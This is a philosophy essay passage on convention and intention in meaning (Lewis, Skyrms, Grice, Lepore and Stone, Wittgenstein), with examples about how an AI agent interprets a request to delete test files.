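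Lewis noticed that he could describe all this without mentioning what the lanterns mean. Yet if the two men regularly follow the first code, two lanterns surely mean that the British are coming by sea, and under the other code they would mean by land. He concluded that the convention determines what the lanterns mean.

Two lanterns might instead be an order to prepare the sea defences. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, sets out Lewis's test for telling statements from orders. A signal is indicative if the receiver has to deliberate about what to do and the sender doesn't. It is imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver only has to act. If the behaviour fits both descriptions, the signal is neutral. Suppose Revere has to consider the tides and the number of men available before he decides how to meet an attack by sea. Then two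 lanterns mean that the British are coming by sea. If the sexton has considered all that and Revere simply carries out a drill, they mean that Revere is to man the coast. Huttegger gives the example of a doctor, who usually tells patients what to do because they couldn't work it out from a diagnosis.

### Truthfulness and trust

English, unlike a code with two or three signals, has no limit on its number of sentences. In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis treated a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings. There are countless such functions, most of which nobody uses. A population uses a particular one, L, when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. The speaker's part is to try never to utter sentences of L that are not true in L, according to Lewis's account as quoted in *Lewis on languages and language* (2009). The hearer's part is to believe what the sentences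 he hears mean in L, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

These two parts correspond to the sexton's and Revere's roles. A woman who comes in from the rain says "It's raining" because she expects her husband to believe her, and he believes her because he expects her to say only what is true in English. Both prefer that people in general keep speaking and believing this way. Their population could instead have used "It's raining" for dry weather, and everyone has reason to believe all of this about everyone else. People can break the convention while still using the language, as Lewis says a man does when he lies in Welsh. When the sentence is a command, the hearer has to make it true by complying.

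In *Language Use Without Trust*, Schwarz points out that Lewis required only truthfulness in 1969, and he wonders whether there was a good reason to add trust. The lantern game suggests there was, because the sexton's careful signals are useless if Revere ignores them. A convention of signalling therefore has to cover what receivers do as well. By counting belief as part of the convention, Lewis came closer to Millikan's view that believing what one hears is conventional.

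Lewis's account does not explain how each sentence came to have its particular meaning. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two imaginary communities that both use L, although names refer through causal connections in one and through speakers' ideas of the bearer in the other. On Lewis's definition, the two communities speak the same language. This need not be a fault, since he was defining what it is for a population to use a language. Jackman's more serious complaint, in *Convention and Language*, is that Lewis's account needs each speaker's thoughts to have their content independently of the language the speaker shares with others. But people often rely on that language to say what somebody thinks. If they are right to do so, Lewis can't use speakers' beliefs to explain which language they share without arguing in a circle.

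### How convention leads back to Grice

Lewis argued that people who signal by convention normally have communicative intentions, although his account might seem to explain meaning without them. When the troops set out by sea, the sexton hangs two lanterns because he wants Revere to prepare for an attack by sea and expects the lanterns to bring this about, so he intends to produce a response. Because the code is common knowledge, he also expects Revere to realise why he hung them. He expects this realisation to be part of Revere's reason for acting, since Revere would have no reason to act if he thought the sexton had hung the lanterns for decoration. These are Grice's three clauses. Lewis doesn't require the sexton to go through this reasoning in his head, so a practised signaller can act from habit, provided he has these reasons.

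The step to the third clause is the least secure. Revere might only have noticed that two lanterns are usually followed by an attack from the sea, much as an animal learns which tracks lead to quail. He would then be acting on the correlation, and a sexton who knew this would not intend him to act because he had recognised the sexton's intention. Lewis's answer is that this Revere is not following a convention, because he has no expectations about the sexton as someone following a code. But this answer depends on Lewis's demanding definition of convention, and someone who prefers Millikan's can accept the lantern code as a convention without accepting that the sexton must have communicative intentions.

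Lewis thinks that speakers who follow a convention normally mean something in Grice's sense, but he agrees with Grice that a speaker can also mean something without one. In Grice's example, the man who shows Mr X a drawing means something by it, although no convention pairs that drawing with a message. However, Lewis denies that communicative intentions are needed to explain what the words or lanterns mean in the population. He explains these meanings using regularities, preferences and expectations, and the intentions follow from these.

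Lewis's account of how hearers understand speakers still depends on their expectations about what speakers do and why. Lepore and Stone, who think that convention settles more of what people convey than Grice allowed, object to this. According to Moldovan's review of their *Imagination and Convention* (2019), they argue that speakers' choices may match because everyone has the same mental mechanisms, not because speakers have learned what to expect of each other. They also point out that honeybees coordinate by dancing, although individual bees may have little choice about how to dance or respond. Lewis's definition of convention excludes the bees because they could not have conformed to a different regularity.

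### Signalling without beliefs

The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied signalling games played by agents that have no beliefs about one another, and perhaps none at all. In some of his models, the agents learn by simple reinforcement. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates the process with urns. In the lantern game, the sexton would have one urn for land attacks and one for sea attacks, each containing a "one lantern" ball and a "two lanterns" ball. Revere would have an urn for each signal, containing a ball for each defence. Every night, the sexton draws a ball from the urn for the attack he sees and hangs that number of lanterns. Revere then draws a ball from the urn for that signal to choose a defence. Both put their balls back, and if the defence was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn he used.

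At the start, the defence is right half the time. Suppose that on the first night the British come by land, the sexton hangs one lantern and Revere prepares for land. The sexton's land urn now has two "one lantern" balls out of three, and Revere's urn for one lantern has two "land" balls out of three. If the British come by land again, the chance of the right defence is 11 in 18, or about 61 per cent. If they come by sea, it falls to 5 in 12, or about 42 per cent, because Revere now tends to prepare for land when he sees one lantern, even if the sexton hung it for a sea attack. The average has risen only from 50 per cent to a little over 51. But each success makes another of the same kind more likely, and the two men gradually come to use different signals for the two attacks.

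*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) states the rule in general form, with the probability of choosing an action proportional to the rewards it has earned so far. It reports a proof by Argiento and colleagues (2009) that, with two states, two signals and two acts, players who follow this rule eventually reach a signalling system. Which of the two possible systems they reach depends on chance. Each player needs only a record of the rewards his own actions have earned, and neither has to know that the other exists.

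Evolution can produce the same result without anyone learning. In the simplest model, each individual inherits one rule for sending and one for receiving, and types that score well become more common. A type's share of the population, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(*u* − *ū*), where *u* is the type's average score and *ū* is the average score of the whole population. Huttegger reports that when there are two equally likely states, the population will almost surely arrive at a signalling system. If the states are not equally likely, or there are more than two states, signals and acts, it can instead end up with a mixture of types that communicate only partly or not at all. Huttegger expects random mutations to move a population out of such mixtures.

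In *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018), small groups of people playing Lewis's game also soon developed conventions about what the signals meant, with no explicit agreement. The result doesn't decide between Lewis and Skyrms, because the players could have been forming expectations about each other or just repeating what had worked.

Artificial agents give a cleaner case, since their designers control what they start with. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained two agents that each saw only their own state but needed to know the other's to do their task. The agents began without any language and could send each other seven tokens. They learned to send tokens that mainly carried information about the sender's own state, although nobody had told them what the tokens should mean. When the environment also played an agent's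 token back to it, the agents learned to detect when the returned token differed from the one sent. Wu and Xiao describe this as comparing the token with what the agent "intended to transmit". This intention concerns only the token itself, so it is much less than a communicative intention.

Skyrms's results undermine the idea that signals can have settled meanings only among creatures who think about each other. They don't refute Lewis's definition of convention, because Skyrms's agents lack the expectations that Lewis requires. The meanings themselves are harder to specify, because once two players have reached a signalling system, the attack, the lanterns and the defence always go together. One lantern is as reliable a sign of a land defence as of a land attack, so Lepore and Stone say that it could mean that the British are coming by land, or that Revere should prepare for this, or both.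 Huttegger says that such signals refer to a state and an act as a pair. Millikan would treat them like the hen's food call, which is both directive and descriptive.

Lewis's test doesn't help here if deliberation requires reasoning, because the urn players don't reason. Huttegger therefore defines deliberation broadly, as any process that turns information into an output such as a decision, and treats the difference between indicative and imperative as a matter of degree. He reads the vervet monkeys' leopard call as imperative because it sends them straight up the trees, and their snake call as indicative because they respond by standing up and looking around.

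It also helps to find cases in which a state is not always paired with the same act. Californian ground squirrels have one alarm call that they mostly give for hawks and other aerial predators, and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the first for a ground predator that is close, and the second for a bird that is far away. The calls follow the urgency of the response more closely than the kind of predator. Huttegger takes the urgent call to be imperative and the other to be indicative.

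By the same test, an instruction can be less purely imperative than its grammar suggests. "Delete all the test files" is purely an order if the user has worked out exactly which files should go and the agent only has to remove them. If the user has left the agent to work out which folders matter, the sentence functions partly as a report that the user wants the tests gone.

### Which convention limits "all"?

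The convention of using English gives "all" a meaning, but it probably does not tie the word to a particular folder. One could say that in English the user's sentence always means that the hearer should delete the test files within whatever range is relevant at the time. The narrow reading would then be correct English, but the user and the agent would still need to coordinate on what was relevant, which takes more than knowing English. Lewis writes that "No convention determines every detail of behavior". For example, a convention to meet at a certain place leaves people free to walk there or ride.

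A more local convention could limit "all". Suppose the members of a team sometimes want an agent to clear one project and sometimes the whole machine. They could type the bare sentence for the project and add "on this machine" for the whole machine, or type the bare sentence for the whole machine and add "in this project" for the project. Either practice would let the agent tell the two requests apart, so the choice between them is arbitrary, like the choice between the lantern codes. If the team has settled on the first practice and its members expect one another to keep to it, they have a convention that limits "all" to the project. In this game, the sentences distinguish states that are facts about what the user wants. The bare sentence can therefore carry information about the user's wishes to an agent that has no representation of the user.

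A habit is easily mistaken for such a convention. If, nine times out of ten, users want only the project cleared, an agent that clears only the project whatever they type will be right 90 per cent of the time. The users then gain nothing by choosing their words carefully, and if they don't, the agent gains nothing by attending to them. This is like the case in which the lanterns never vary and Revere never looks at them, except that the unequal odds make ignoring the signal succeed far more often. An observer could tell the habit from a convention by typing "Delete all the test files on this machine" and seeing whether the agent still cleared only the project.

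A user may also have habits that nobody else shares. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate her past and future selves. For example, a user might always put tests she no longer needs in a folder called "old", so that months later she knows what she can safely delete. An agent that found this folder would have good evidence about which files she was likely to mean. But she adopted the habit to coordinate with herself, and she can't count on it to make her instruction clear unless she expects the agent to know about it.

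Whether an agent can be party to any of these conventions depends on whose account one accepts. Lewis says that a child who conforms to the regularities of a language without a reason is not party to its convention, and he would presumably say the same of an agent that had only acquired a habit in training. But he also discusses riders who guide their horses by shouting "gee" and "haw". The riders coordinate with one another so that a horse trained by one will obey the rest, while the horses only respond. Users and the people who train agents could share a convention about "all" in the same way, with the agents only responding as trained. A user could then rely on an agent that someone else trained, just as a rider can rely on someone else's horse.

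None of this helps a user and an agent who have no convention to draw on. Lewis thinks people in a new situation look for a past one that is conspicuously like it, so he faces the same difficulty as Millikan when a request fits two precedents. Unlike her, he thinks the right precedent is the one each party expects the other to follow, so the agent has to consider which one this user would expect it to have in mind.

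## Whether “Can you pass the salt?” is understood by convention or by inference

A diner who says "Can you pass the salt?" has literally asked whether her neighbour is able to pass it. If he says "Yes" and goes on eating, he has misunderstood her. Philosophers call this an indirect request, because she makes the request by asking a question. It has been a standard example since John Searle discussed it in 1975. Lewis and Millikan both explain how a form of words can become associated with a certain response, but the usual response to a question is an answer, and the diner wants her neighbour to pass the salt. Either English has a further convention for sentences like hers, or her neighbour has to infer what she wants.

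### From the question to the request

On the Gricean explanation, he works it out. Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, which he called the Cooperative Principle, and he spelled out this expectation in maxims such as being relevant and saying enough. If a speaker's words would make a poor contribution when taken literally, a hearer who still assumes that she is cooperating will look for something else she could mean. Grice called this further meaning a conversational implicature. He developed the idea mainly for statements, but it extends naturally to requests. The neighbour could reason as follows:

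1. She has asked whether he is able to pass the salt.
2. He assumes that she is cooperating, so her question has some point.
3. She can see the salt beside his hand. She already knows the answer, so she isn't asking in order to find out.
4. She must therefore mean something more than the question.
5. It makes sense to ask people only for things they are able to do, so someone who raises his ability may be leading up to a request. They are at dinner, where people often want salt.
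6. Nothing suggests that she wants anything else, so she is asking him to pass the salt, and she expects him to realise this.

The fifth step comes from Searle, who noticed that many indirect requests mention a condition that must hold for the request to make sense. The conclusion is about what the diner intends to communicate, so anyone who reasons this way is recovering an intention.

Harris (2016), in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, explains three marks of an implicature with the example of a customer who asks a waiter, "Can I have the french toast?" First, the implicature is calculable: the waiter could work it out by argument, even if he in fact grasps it at once. Second, it is cancellable, since the customer can add without contradicting herself that she doesn't want any and is only wondering whether it is available. Third, it is nondetachable: if the request depends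 on what she said rather than how she put it, another sentence with the same meaning should convey it equally well.

The philosopher Rod Bertolet argued that there are no indirect speech acts, and that the diner performs only one act, asking a question, which merely functions as a request. *On Indirect Speech Acts and Linguistic Communication* (2009) is a reply to him. Bertolet's view would explain why the neighbour passes the salt, since he can see what she wants. It less easily explains why, if he ignored her, she could complain that she had asked him for it.

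### Lepore and Stone's conventional account

In *Imagination and Convention* (2015), Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued that the rules of English make "Can you pass the salt?" a request. Much of their evidence concerns the third mark. "Am I able to have the French toast?" seems to be the same question as "Can I have the French toast?", but it is a much less natural way to order breakfast. "Are you capable of passing the salt?" similarly sounds like a question about the hearer's physical ability. If hearers derived the request from the literal question, these rewordings should work as well as the versions with "can".

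Lepore and Stone, in *Explicit Indirection*, add two kinds of evidence. English speakers can attach "please" to "I'd like a drink" but not to "I'm thirsty", although either remark might get them a drink. This suggests that the first sentence is grammatically a kind of request and the second is a hint. Languages also differ in which indirect forms they use. Hungarian speakers apologise with a sentence that literally means "Don't be angry", which an English speaker could not have predicted from the Gricean maxims alone. Critics have attributed such differences to local habits of interpretation, but Lepore and Stone reply that speakers would have to learn those habits too, from the patterns around them.

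Harris agrees that the request reading of "Can I have the french toast?" is more conventional than Griceans have thought. But he points out that a sentence that is generally a poor way to convey an implicature can work well in the right setting. "Am I able to have the French toast?" usually sounds odd as an order, but suppose a customer with an allergy has sent the waiter to ask the cook which dishes are safe. When the waiter comes back, the question is a natural way to order the French toast if the answer is yes. So although the form's usual oddness shows that no convention makes it a request, hearers can still understand it as one in a special setting.

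Mena (2017) suggests that a convention of this kind may be compatible with Gricean reasoning, and Searle thought that a Gricean inference had become a convention. Simons and Zollman (2019), in *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, also take a middle position, treating indirect requests as "natural conventions" that fall within Lewis's definition. A middle position is attractive because the practice is partly reasoned and partly accidental. Speakers ask about ability because it is a sensible way to lead up to a request, but English speakers could have settled on "are you capable of" instead of "can you".

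### A question with a preference attached

If the request is conventional in English, an account of the convention has to include what the sentence means. Lepore and Stone first suggested that "can" is ambiguous. "Can you play Chopin's E minor prelude?" may be a question about how a friend's piano lessons are going, or a request to hear the piece now. Lenny Clapp, reviewing *Imagination and Convention*, objected that someone who says "I'm going to the bank" normally means either a river bank or a financial institution, while someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" to get the salt is both asking a question and making a request. This is why "I'd be glad to" and "No, I can't" are both good replies.

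In *Explicit Indirection*, Lepore and Stone propose a meaning that includes the question. On its request reading, the sentence raises the question whether the neighbour can pass the salt and expresses a preference that he pass it if he can. They make this exact with a formal model from William Starr. In the model, a conversation has a set of alternatives, each made up of possible situations, and a ranking of some alternatives above others. A statement rules situations out, a question separates alternatives, and an imperative ranks one above another. Let *p* stand for "you pass the salt" and ◊*p* for "you can pass the salt". The request reading is then:

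?◊*p* ; if (⊳◊*p*) (!*p*)

In the formula, the question mark raises an issue, the triangle adds information, and the exclamation mark establishes a preference. Suppose there are three possible situations. In A the neighbour can pass the salt and does, in B he can but doesn't, and in C he can't. The question separates C from the other two, and the conditional preference ranks A above B. If he answers yes, C is ruled out and the conversation contains a plain preference for A over B, just as if the diner had said "Pass the salt". If he answers no, Lepore and Stone say of the preference that "it's as though it was never there", because only C remains and there is nothing to rank.

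This also explains why the indirect form is polite. A neighbour who doesn't want to help can avoid refusing by saying that he can't reach the salt. The sentence is still ambiguous, because the bare question is a separate reading, but its two readings now overlap. Lepore and Stone compare this to "climb", which can mean going up, clambering hand over hand, or both.

In this account, the preference is part of what Lepore and Stone call the conversational record, a public tally of what the participants have put forward, and not a state of the diner's mind. They take the idea from Lewis's scoreboard for conversation. *Two questions about interpretive effects* (Stainton and Viger, 2018) lists indirect speech acts among the things that Lepore and Stone count as changes to this scoreboard. People can put a preference on the record insincerely, as when they press a guest to stay longer and hope that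 he will leave. Lepore and Stone therefore no longer say that the sentence encodes a request, and they call their earlier treatment of the matter "too cavalier". They now say that it encodes a preference, which amounts to a request only when the speaker is serious and stands in a suitable relation to the hearer.

A woman who wants to join a yoga class that often fills up might ask "Can I still get a spot in tomorrow's 6:30 class?" or "Is it still possible to reserve a spot in tomorrow's 6:30 class?" Her wishes are equally obvious either way. Yet a polite receptionist may answer the first question by adding her to the class, and the second by saying that it is possible and asking whether she would like a spot. According to Lepore and Stone, the receptionist may act on a preference that the woman has put on the record, but should check before acting on one that he has only inferred. A Gricean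 could say that she intends less by the second question, since she may want to keep the decision open. But that doesn't explain, without appealing to a convention, why choosing "is it possible" over "can I" conveys the difference.

### Direct intentionalism

Lepore and Stone keep a role for intentions but reject Grice's view, which they call prospective intentionalism because it derives an utterance's meaning from the changes the speaker plans to bring about. They object that there is no principled way to separate the intentions that give an utterance its meaning from the speaker's other plans. The diner intends her neighbour to pass the salt, but she also intends to season her soup, to enjoy the meal and perhaps to start a conversation.

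On their own view, direct intentionalism, the speaker needs only a basic intention to contribute whatever meaning the language gives her sentence. They compare this to picking up an object within reach, where the person simply intends to grasp it. They also compare it to using a name. Someone who uses "Gödel" refers to Gödel if he intends to take part in the practice of using that name, even if he knows little about the man. The speaker's intentions also determine which sentence she has uttered when the same sounds fit more than one. In "Jane hit the man with the baseball bat", the speaker's intention determines whether the man or Jane had the bat.

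One consequence is that people can say things they never had in mind. Suppose one person mentions going to the bank, meaning a branch of Wells Fargo, and another, thinking of the river, asks whether Kim and Sandy are going too. For Lepore and Stone, the second person has inadvertently asked whether Kim and Sandy are going to Wells Fargo. The first speaker's intention selected a meaning for "bank", and the rules for omitting words carried that meaning into the reply.

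Clapp doubts that direct intentionalism is a rival to Grice's view, because Grice was analysing what speakers mean and Lepore and Stone are describing what their sentences contribute. Simons (2016) makes a similar point in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, noting that Grice also distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it, and would otherwise have had no use for implicatures. She is right, so the dispute about the salt is partly about whether to count the request as part of what the sentence means, as Lepore and Stone do, or as part of what the speaker means, as Grice does. But they do disagree in substance about whether conventions of meaning rest on speakers' intentions, and about whether a speaker's further intentions ever add to the public content of what she says.

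### Harris's four challenges

Harris defends Grice by comparing what convention and intention require of a hearer. People learn a convention in a finite time, so a finite list of rules must be able to capture it, and a mechanical procedure could apply those rules. There is no such limit on what might help someone work out another person's intentions. If understanding some feature of an utterance takes open-ended inference, Harris concludes, convention alone can't give the utterance that feature. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the inference must be about the speaker's mind. A hearer might draw just as freely on facts about the topic, the surroundings and what usually happens next. Harris gives four kinds of case in which hearers need open-ended inference.

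His first is ambiguity. A person who says "I forgot how good beer tastes" may have given up drinking, or may have been drinking only bad beer. Knowing about the speaker's family, friends or local bar could help the hearer decide. Lepore and Stone accept that choosing between readings takes inference, but they reply that the speaker's intention only selects a convention, which then supplies the content. This is a good defence of convention as the source of the content, but it concedes a good deal, because the right reading now depends on a fact about the speaker that the hearer has to find out. On this account, convention makes it possible to read "Can you pass the salt?" as a request, but the neighbour has to rely on something else to choose that reading.

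The second challenge is indirect communication without a fixed form. Harris imagines his wife saying "It's 6AM" on three mornings. On the first he has a flight to catch, and she is telling him to get up. On the second he has been writing all night, and she wants an explanation. On the third they are climbing a mountain to see the sunrise, and she means that the sun is about to appear. No rule of English links the sentence to any of these messages. Lepore and Stone say that with many such utterances the speaker invites the hearer to think something through for himself, and there is no single message to recover. They treat metaphor this way, and they give a related account of Grice's stranded driver, who hears that there is a garage around the corner. In *Semantics, coherence, and intentions*, they say that a conventional pattern of discourse links the remark to the driver's problem as a proposed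 solution. He can then imagine walking there with a can, having the car towed, or getting some other help.

Harris answers that a husband who took "It's 6AM" as congratulations on a good night's work would have misinterpreted his wife, and there can be no misinterpretation unless some interpretations are correct. Lepore and Stone could say that he had misjudged her purpose and not her words, as he might misjudge why she slammed a door. But this defense is harder to maintain when the rest of the conversation depends on the indirect message. In one of Simons's examples, a person invited to lunch says "I have to finish this grading", and the other replies "Oh well. Maybe next time." The reply makes sense only if both take the remark about grading as a refusal, so the record must include the refusal if it is to explain which replies make sense. Lepore and Stone would have to add a conventional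 pattern for refusing by giving an excuse, and they might end up needing a pattern for everything that Grice called an implicature.

Harris raises another problem for their argument about metaphor, and it applies directly to "all the test files". They argue that Romeo can't be communicating a particular belief when he says that Juliet is the sun, because he can't expect anyone to identify which belief he has in mind. Harris borrows a plainer example from Ray Buchanan. Before a party, Chet tells Tim that every beer is in the bucket. He could mean the beers in the house, the beers they bought, or the beers they plan to drink that night. Tim has no reason to choose one of these over the others, so by the same argument Chet hasn't communicated anything either. Buchanan proposes relaxing the standard of success, so that Tim understands Chet if he arrives at any reading of the right general kind.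 This seems sensible for the beer, but it weakens the idea that understanding means matching one definite intention.

Harris's third challenge concerns communication by wholly unconventional means. Grice remarked that if his college cut his salary by one pound, he might accuse it of insulting him. No convention makes a one-pound pay cut an insult, yet the message is clear. Lepore and Stone suggest that in some novel cases the hearer guesses at a new convention on the spot. But when the hearer has only this one act to go on, guessing what convention the speaker might be inventing takes the same information as guessing what she means. Harris adds that if hearers can do this, they can interpret speakers without the help of existing conventions, which undermines the claim that there is nothing definite to interpret in such cases. The better reply is to concede that the pay cut is understood by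 inference. In Clapp's example of charades, a player who lays four fingers on her forearm is using a convention for "four syllables", but she uses no convention when she writhes on the floor to suggest an apocalypse. Lepore and Stone can accept a Gricean account of the writhing and still hold that the request for salt is understood by convention, like the four fingers.

The fourth challenge concerns where conventions come from. According to Harris, every account of how a convention begins has people first doing the thing without a convention, until one way of doing it catches on. People must then have been able to communicate before they had conventions for it, so communication can't be essentially conventional. Skyrms's urn players are a counterexample to the Gricean reading of this argument, since they settle on a code without ever having communicative intentions. Harris is probably right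 about the history of human languages, and Lepore and Stone themselves say that conventional meaning grows out of improvised meaning. They can still insist that a convention's present authority is separate from its origin. Similarly, people may have first used seashells as money because they liked how the shells looked, but later traders could pay with shells that nobody found attractive.

### Simons's argument from language learning

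Simons makes a related argument about children, who usually have many things in view that an unfamiliar word could name. She argues that they choose among them by working out what the speaker is doing. In one experiment she describes, eighteen-month-olds were playing with a toy they had no name for when an adult said "Look, a modi!" The children looked up to see what the adult was looking at and attached the word to that object, not to the toy in their hands. In another, two-year-olds heard an adult say she was going to "plunk" Big Bird. She then did one thing to the puppet by accident, saying "whoops", and another on purpose. The children took "plunk" to mean the deliberate action.

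Simons concludes that, since children can find the intention that matters for a word's meaning, there must be a way to separate it from the speaker's other plans, contrary to Lepore and Stone. Simons also concludes that, since children generalise over what people intend when they use a word, the word's conventional meaning is itself a generalisation about those intentions, as Grice thought.

The first conclusion is well supported, at least for simple words, but the second is more doubtful. Stone objected in conversation that the experiments don't involve Gricean communicative intentions. An adult who looks at a toy and names it has an intention concerning the toy, and a child can recognise that intention without thinking that the adult intends her to recognise anything. Simons replies that very young children distinguish communicative acts from others, but concedes that this shows only that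 they can look for a communicative intention, not that they do so to learn words.

In a broader reply to their critics, Lepore and Stone agree that there is powerful evidence that recognising intentions is crucial for learning a language, but deny that this puts intentions at the centre of semantics. Similarly, a child may learn how the knight moves in chess by watching what her father is trying to do with it, but the rule makes a move legal, not anyone's intention. Simons could answer that the rule itself exists only because players intend to follow it. That dispute would be about what conventions are, which experiments with toddlers can't settle.

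Simons's examples of slips of the tongue are harder for Lepore and Stone to explain. Her father, who sometimes mixes up his grandsons' names, might say on the telephone that Alon looked impressive in his kung fu performance. Simons knows he means Isaac, because Alon doesn't do kung fu. She can reply "Yes, he's been practising a lot", and "he" then refers to Isaac, although on the conventional record they are talking about Alon. She could also have laughed and asked whether Alon had taken up kung fu, and then the conversation would have been about Alon. Simons concludes that hearers can choose whether to go by the words or by the evident intention. A record that follows only the words can't explain why "he" refers to Isaac after the first reply.

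### Comprehension without mindreading

These arguments don't settle whether the diner's neighbour actually thinks about her intentions. If hearers derive the request by the six steps above, they should understand the literal question first, and those who are poor at mindreading should have trouble understanding the request.

Marilyn Shatz (1978), in *On the Development of Communicative Understandings*, studied how two-year-olds respond to sentences such as "Can you talk on the telephone?" Some children heard this after a series of instructions, when an adult would take it as another instruction. Others heard it after questions about who talks on the telephone, when an adult would answer yes or no. The children often acted, even after the questions. Shatz proposed that small children start with a simple rule of responding to speech by doing something. A child who follows this rule complies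 with an indirect request without first working out that a literal answer would be pointless. But these children are poor evidence for Lepore and Stone's account, because a child who acts whether or not the speaker wants action hasn't yet learned the difference between the sentence's two readings.

Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin (2003), in *Meaning Theory and Autistic Speakers*, base their argument on autistic adults and older children who speak and understand a language well but fail tests of false belief such as the Sally-Anne test. In the best-known study, by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith (1985), 16 of 20 autistic children failed it, compared with 4 of 27 typically developing children and 2 of 14 with Down's syndrome, although the autistic children had the highest verbal ability of the three groups. Glüer and Pagin reason that speakers who can't think about other people's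 thoughts can't have the intentions that Grice's account requires, or the expectations about others' beliefs that Lewis's requires. If these speakers mean things by their words, neither account is true of everyone who uses a language.

The argument depends on how much a failed test shows. Four of the autistic children passed, and some who fail as children pass later. As Millikan says of three-year-olds, a child who fails can still understand what people are trying to do, which matters more for requests. But the argument does make it harder to claim that every competent speaker has Gricean intentions about other people's beliefs.

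In *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts*, Mikhail Kissine and colleagues (2015) tested indirect requests by giving a Mr Potato Head toy to 15 autistic children aged seven to twelve. An adult made a statement that, in that setting, served as an instruction to put a piece of clothing on the toy, and the children complied. When the adult later used the same sentence to comment on a picture, they did not act on it. Since the words were the same each time, the children were not just reacting to the wording. But the toy and the picture were in plain view, so the children could have relied on the setting without considering the speaker's mind, as Millikan would expect.

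The evidence from brain imaging is mixed. In *Pragmatics in Action*, Markus van Ackeren and colleagues (2012) measured people's brain activity while presenting sentences with pictures. A remark such as "It is very hot here" is a request to open the window when shown with a picture of a window, but only a description when shown with a picture of a desert. The requests produced more activity in areas that control movement and in much of the network that responds when people think about others' mental states. This is the clearest sign that people mindread when they understand indirect requests. But these requests were hints, with no conventional form such as "can you", and Lepore and Stone would also expect people to think more about a hint. The activity might also come after understanding, if people first grasp that someone wants the window open and then wonder about that person.

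Cory Shain and colleagues (2023) report the opposite kind of result in *No Evidence of Theory of Mind Reasoning in the Human Language Network*. They examined the brain areas that respond to language in 151 people. These areas responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to control stories, but the researchers traced most of the difference to the wording of the stories and found no such difference in a mindreading task without words. The result is evidence against the idea that mindreading takes place in the language areas, but not against Harris's view, which places it outside the language system.

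*A Tripartite Structure of Pragmatic Language Abilities* (Floyd et al., 2025), a study of individual differences, bears on whether convention and inference are separate abilities. Sammy Floyd and colleagues gave 376 people about eight hours of tests, with 20 tasks on language that goes beyond the literal. After allowing for general cognitive ability, they found that performance fell into three clusters, and the pattern largely held in a second sample of 400 people. They interpret the clusters as understanding social conventions, interpreting tone of voice, and inferring causes from knowledge of the world. Indirect requests belong to the first cluster, but this doesn't clearly support Lepore and Stone, because the cluster also includes irony and conversational implicatures, which they don't explain by linguistic convention in the same way and which Griceans regard as prime cases of intention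 recovery. The researchers chose the label "social conventions" after seeing which tasks went together, and people might do well on all of these tasks because they are good at judging what speakers intend. The study suggests that working out why someone said something differs from working out what caused an event in a story.

The findings make it unlikely that people always go through the six steps, and they suggest that familiar forms and unfamiliar hints call for different amounts of thought about the speaker. They don't show whether Grice or Lepore and Stone are right about what makes the diner's utterance a request. Even if her neighbour passes the salt from pure habit, Grice can say that her intention made it a request and that the habit usually matches such intentions. Lepore and Stone can likewise accept that he thinks about her intentions every time, and say that he does so to find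 out which of two conventional readings she has chosen.

### “Could you clear out the test files?”

The user might have phrased the instruction as a question, such as "Could you clear out the test files?" An agent that took this literally would answer that it could and leave the files in place. But English allows a second reading, and the form accepts "please", so by Lepore and Stone's test the user has put on record a preference that the agent clear out the files if it can. That is usually enough for the agent to treat the question as a request, and it would be odd to insist that it first work out why the user asked about its abilities.

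The agent still has to choose how to read a question in the conventional form. Suppose the user is setting up the agent's permissions and has just asked whether it could read the logs and whether it could restart the server. "Could you clear out the test files?" is then probably another question about what the agent can do. An agent that deleted the files would make the same mistake as Shatz's two-year-olds, with worse results. The earlier questions are enough to indicate the right reading, whether the agent uses them as evidence of the user's intention or as part of a pattern in which such questions call for answers. If the agent is still unsure, answering first and offering to delete the files is safer, as the receptionist does with the more cautious of the two questions about the yoga class.

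On Lepore and Stone's account, the user's preference is conditional on the agent's being able to clear out the files. If the agent lacks the necessary permission, the user hasn't asked for anything beyond an answer, so the agent should say that it can't and not look for a way around the restriction. A plain "Delete all the test files" doesn't include that condition, though the user may take it for granted.

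Neither reading determines which files are "the test files". A convention for making requests with "could you" settles what kind of response the user wants, but it leaves the choice of folders as open as the choice of beers in Chet's remark. Buchanan's remedy helps up to a point. The user may have no view on whether the files in the project's backup folder should be removed, so an agent could have understood the request whether it removed them or not. But on any reading the user would recognise, the colleague's files should be left alone, and the agent needs some way of knowing that.

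## Wittgenstein's builders and the pupil who continues a number series

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) holds that an utterance is a command if it plays a certain part in what people do, whatever its grammatical form. He mentions that a language could therefore do without imperatives and use questions for every command. A speaker of such a language might give a command by saying "Would you like to clear out the test files?" Later in the book he asks how a command can settle what counts as obeying it in cases nobody has considered. He uses the example of a pupil who continues a number series to argue against the natural Gricean answer, which is that the speaker's intention settles it. But his discussion of commands begins with a simpler example.

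### Orders on a building site

A builder is working with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and his assistant has to pass them to him in the order he needs them. When he calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab. Their language has only four words, one for each kind of stone, and Wittgenstein asks the reader to think of it as complete, perhaps the only language of a whole tribe. A teacher trains the tribe's children by pointing to the stones and saying the words, and the children practise responding. The teacher can't explain the words, because the children don't yet have a language in which to follow an explanation. The calls and responses form a signalling system in Lewis's sense, but Wittgenstein says nothing about what the builder and the assistant expect of each other.

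People often sum up Wittgenstein's conclusion as "meaning is use". Someone knows what "slab" means if they know when the builder calls it out, what the assistant does in response and how the tribe teaches the word. Adding that "slab" signifies this kind of stone would help only a person who knew how the calls worked but had confused slabs with blocks. Pointing at a stone doesn't give the word its meaning by itself, since different training could have taught the children to keep away from that stone. Wittgenstein compares this to a rod that is a brake lever only as part of a whole brake.

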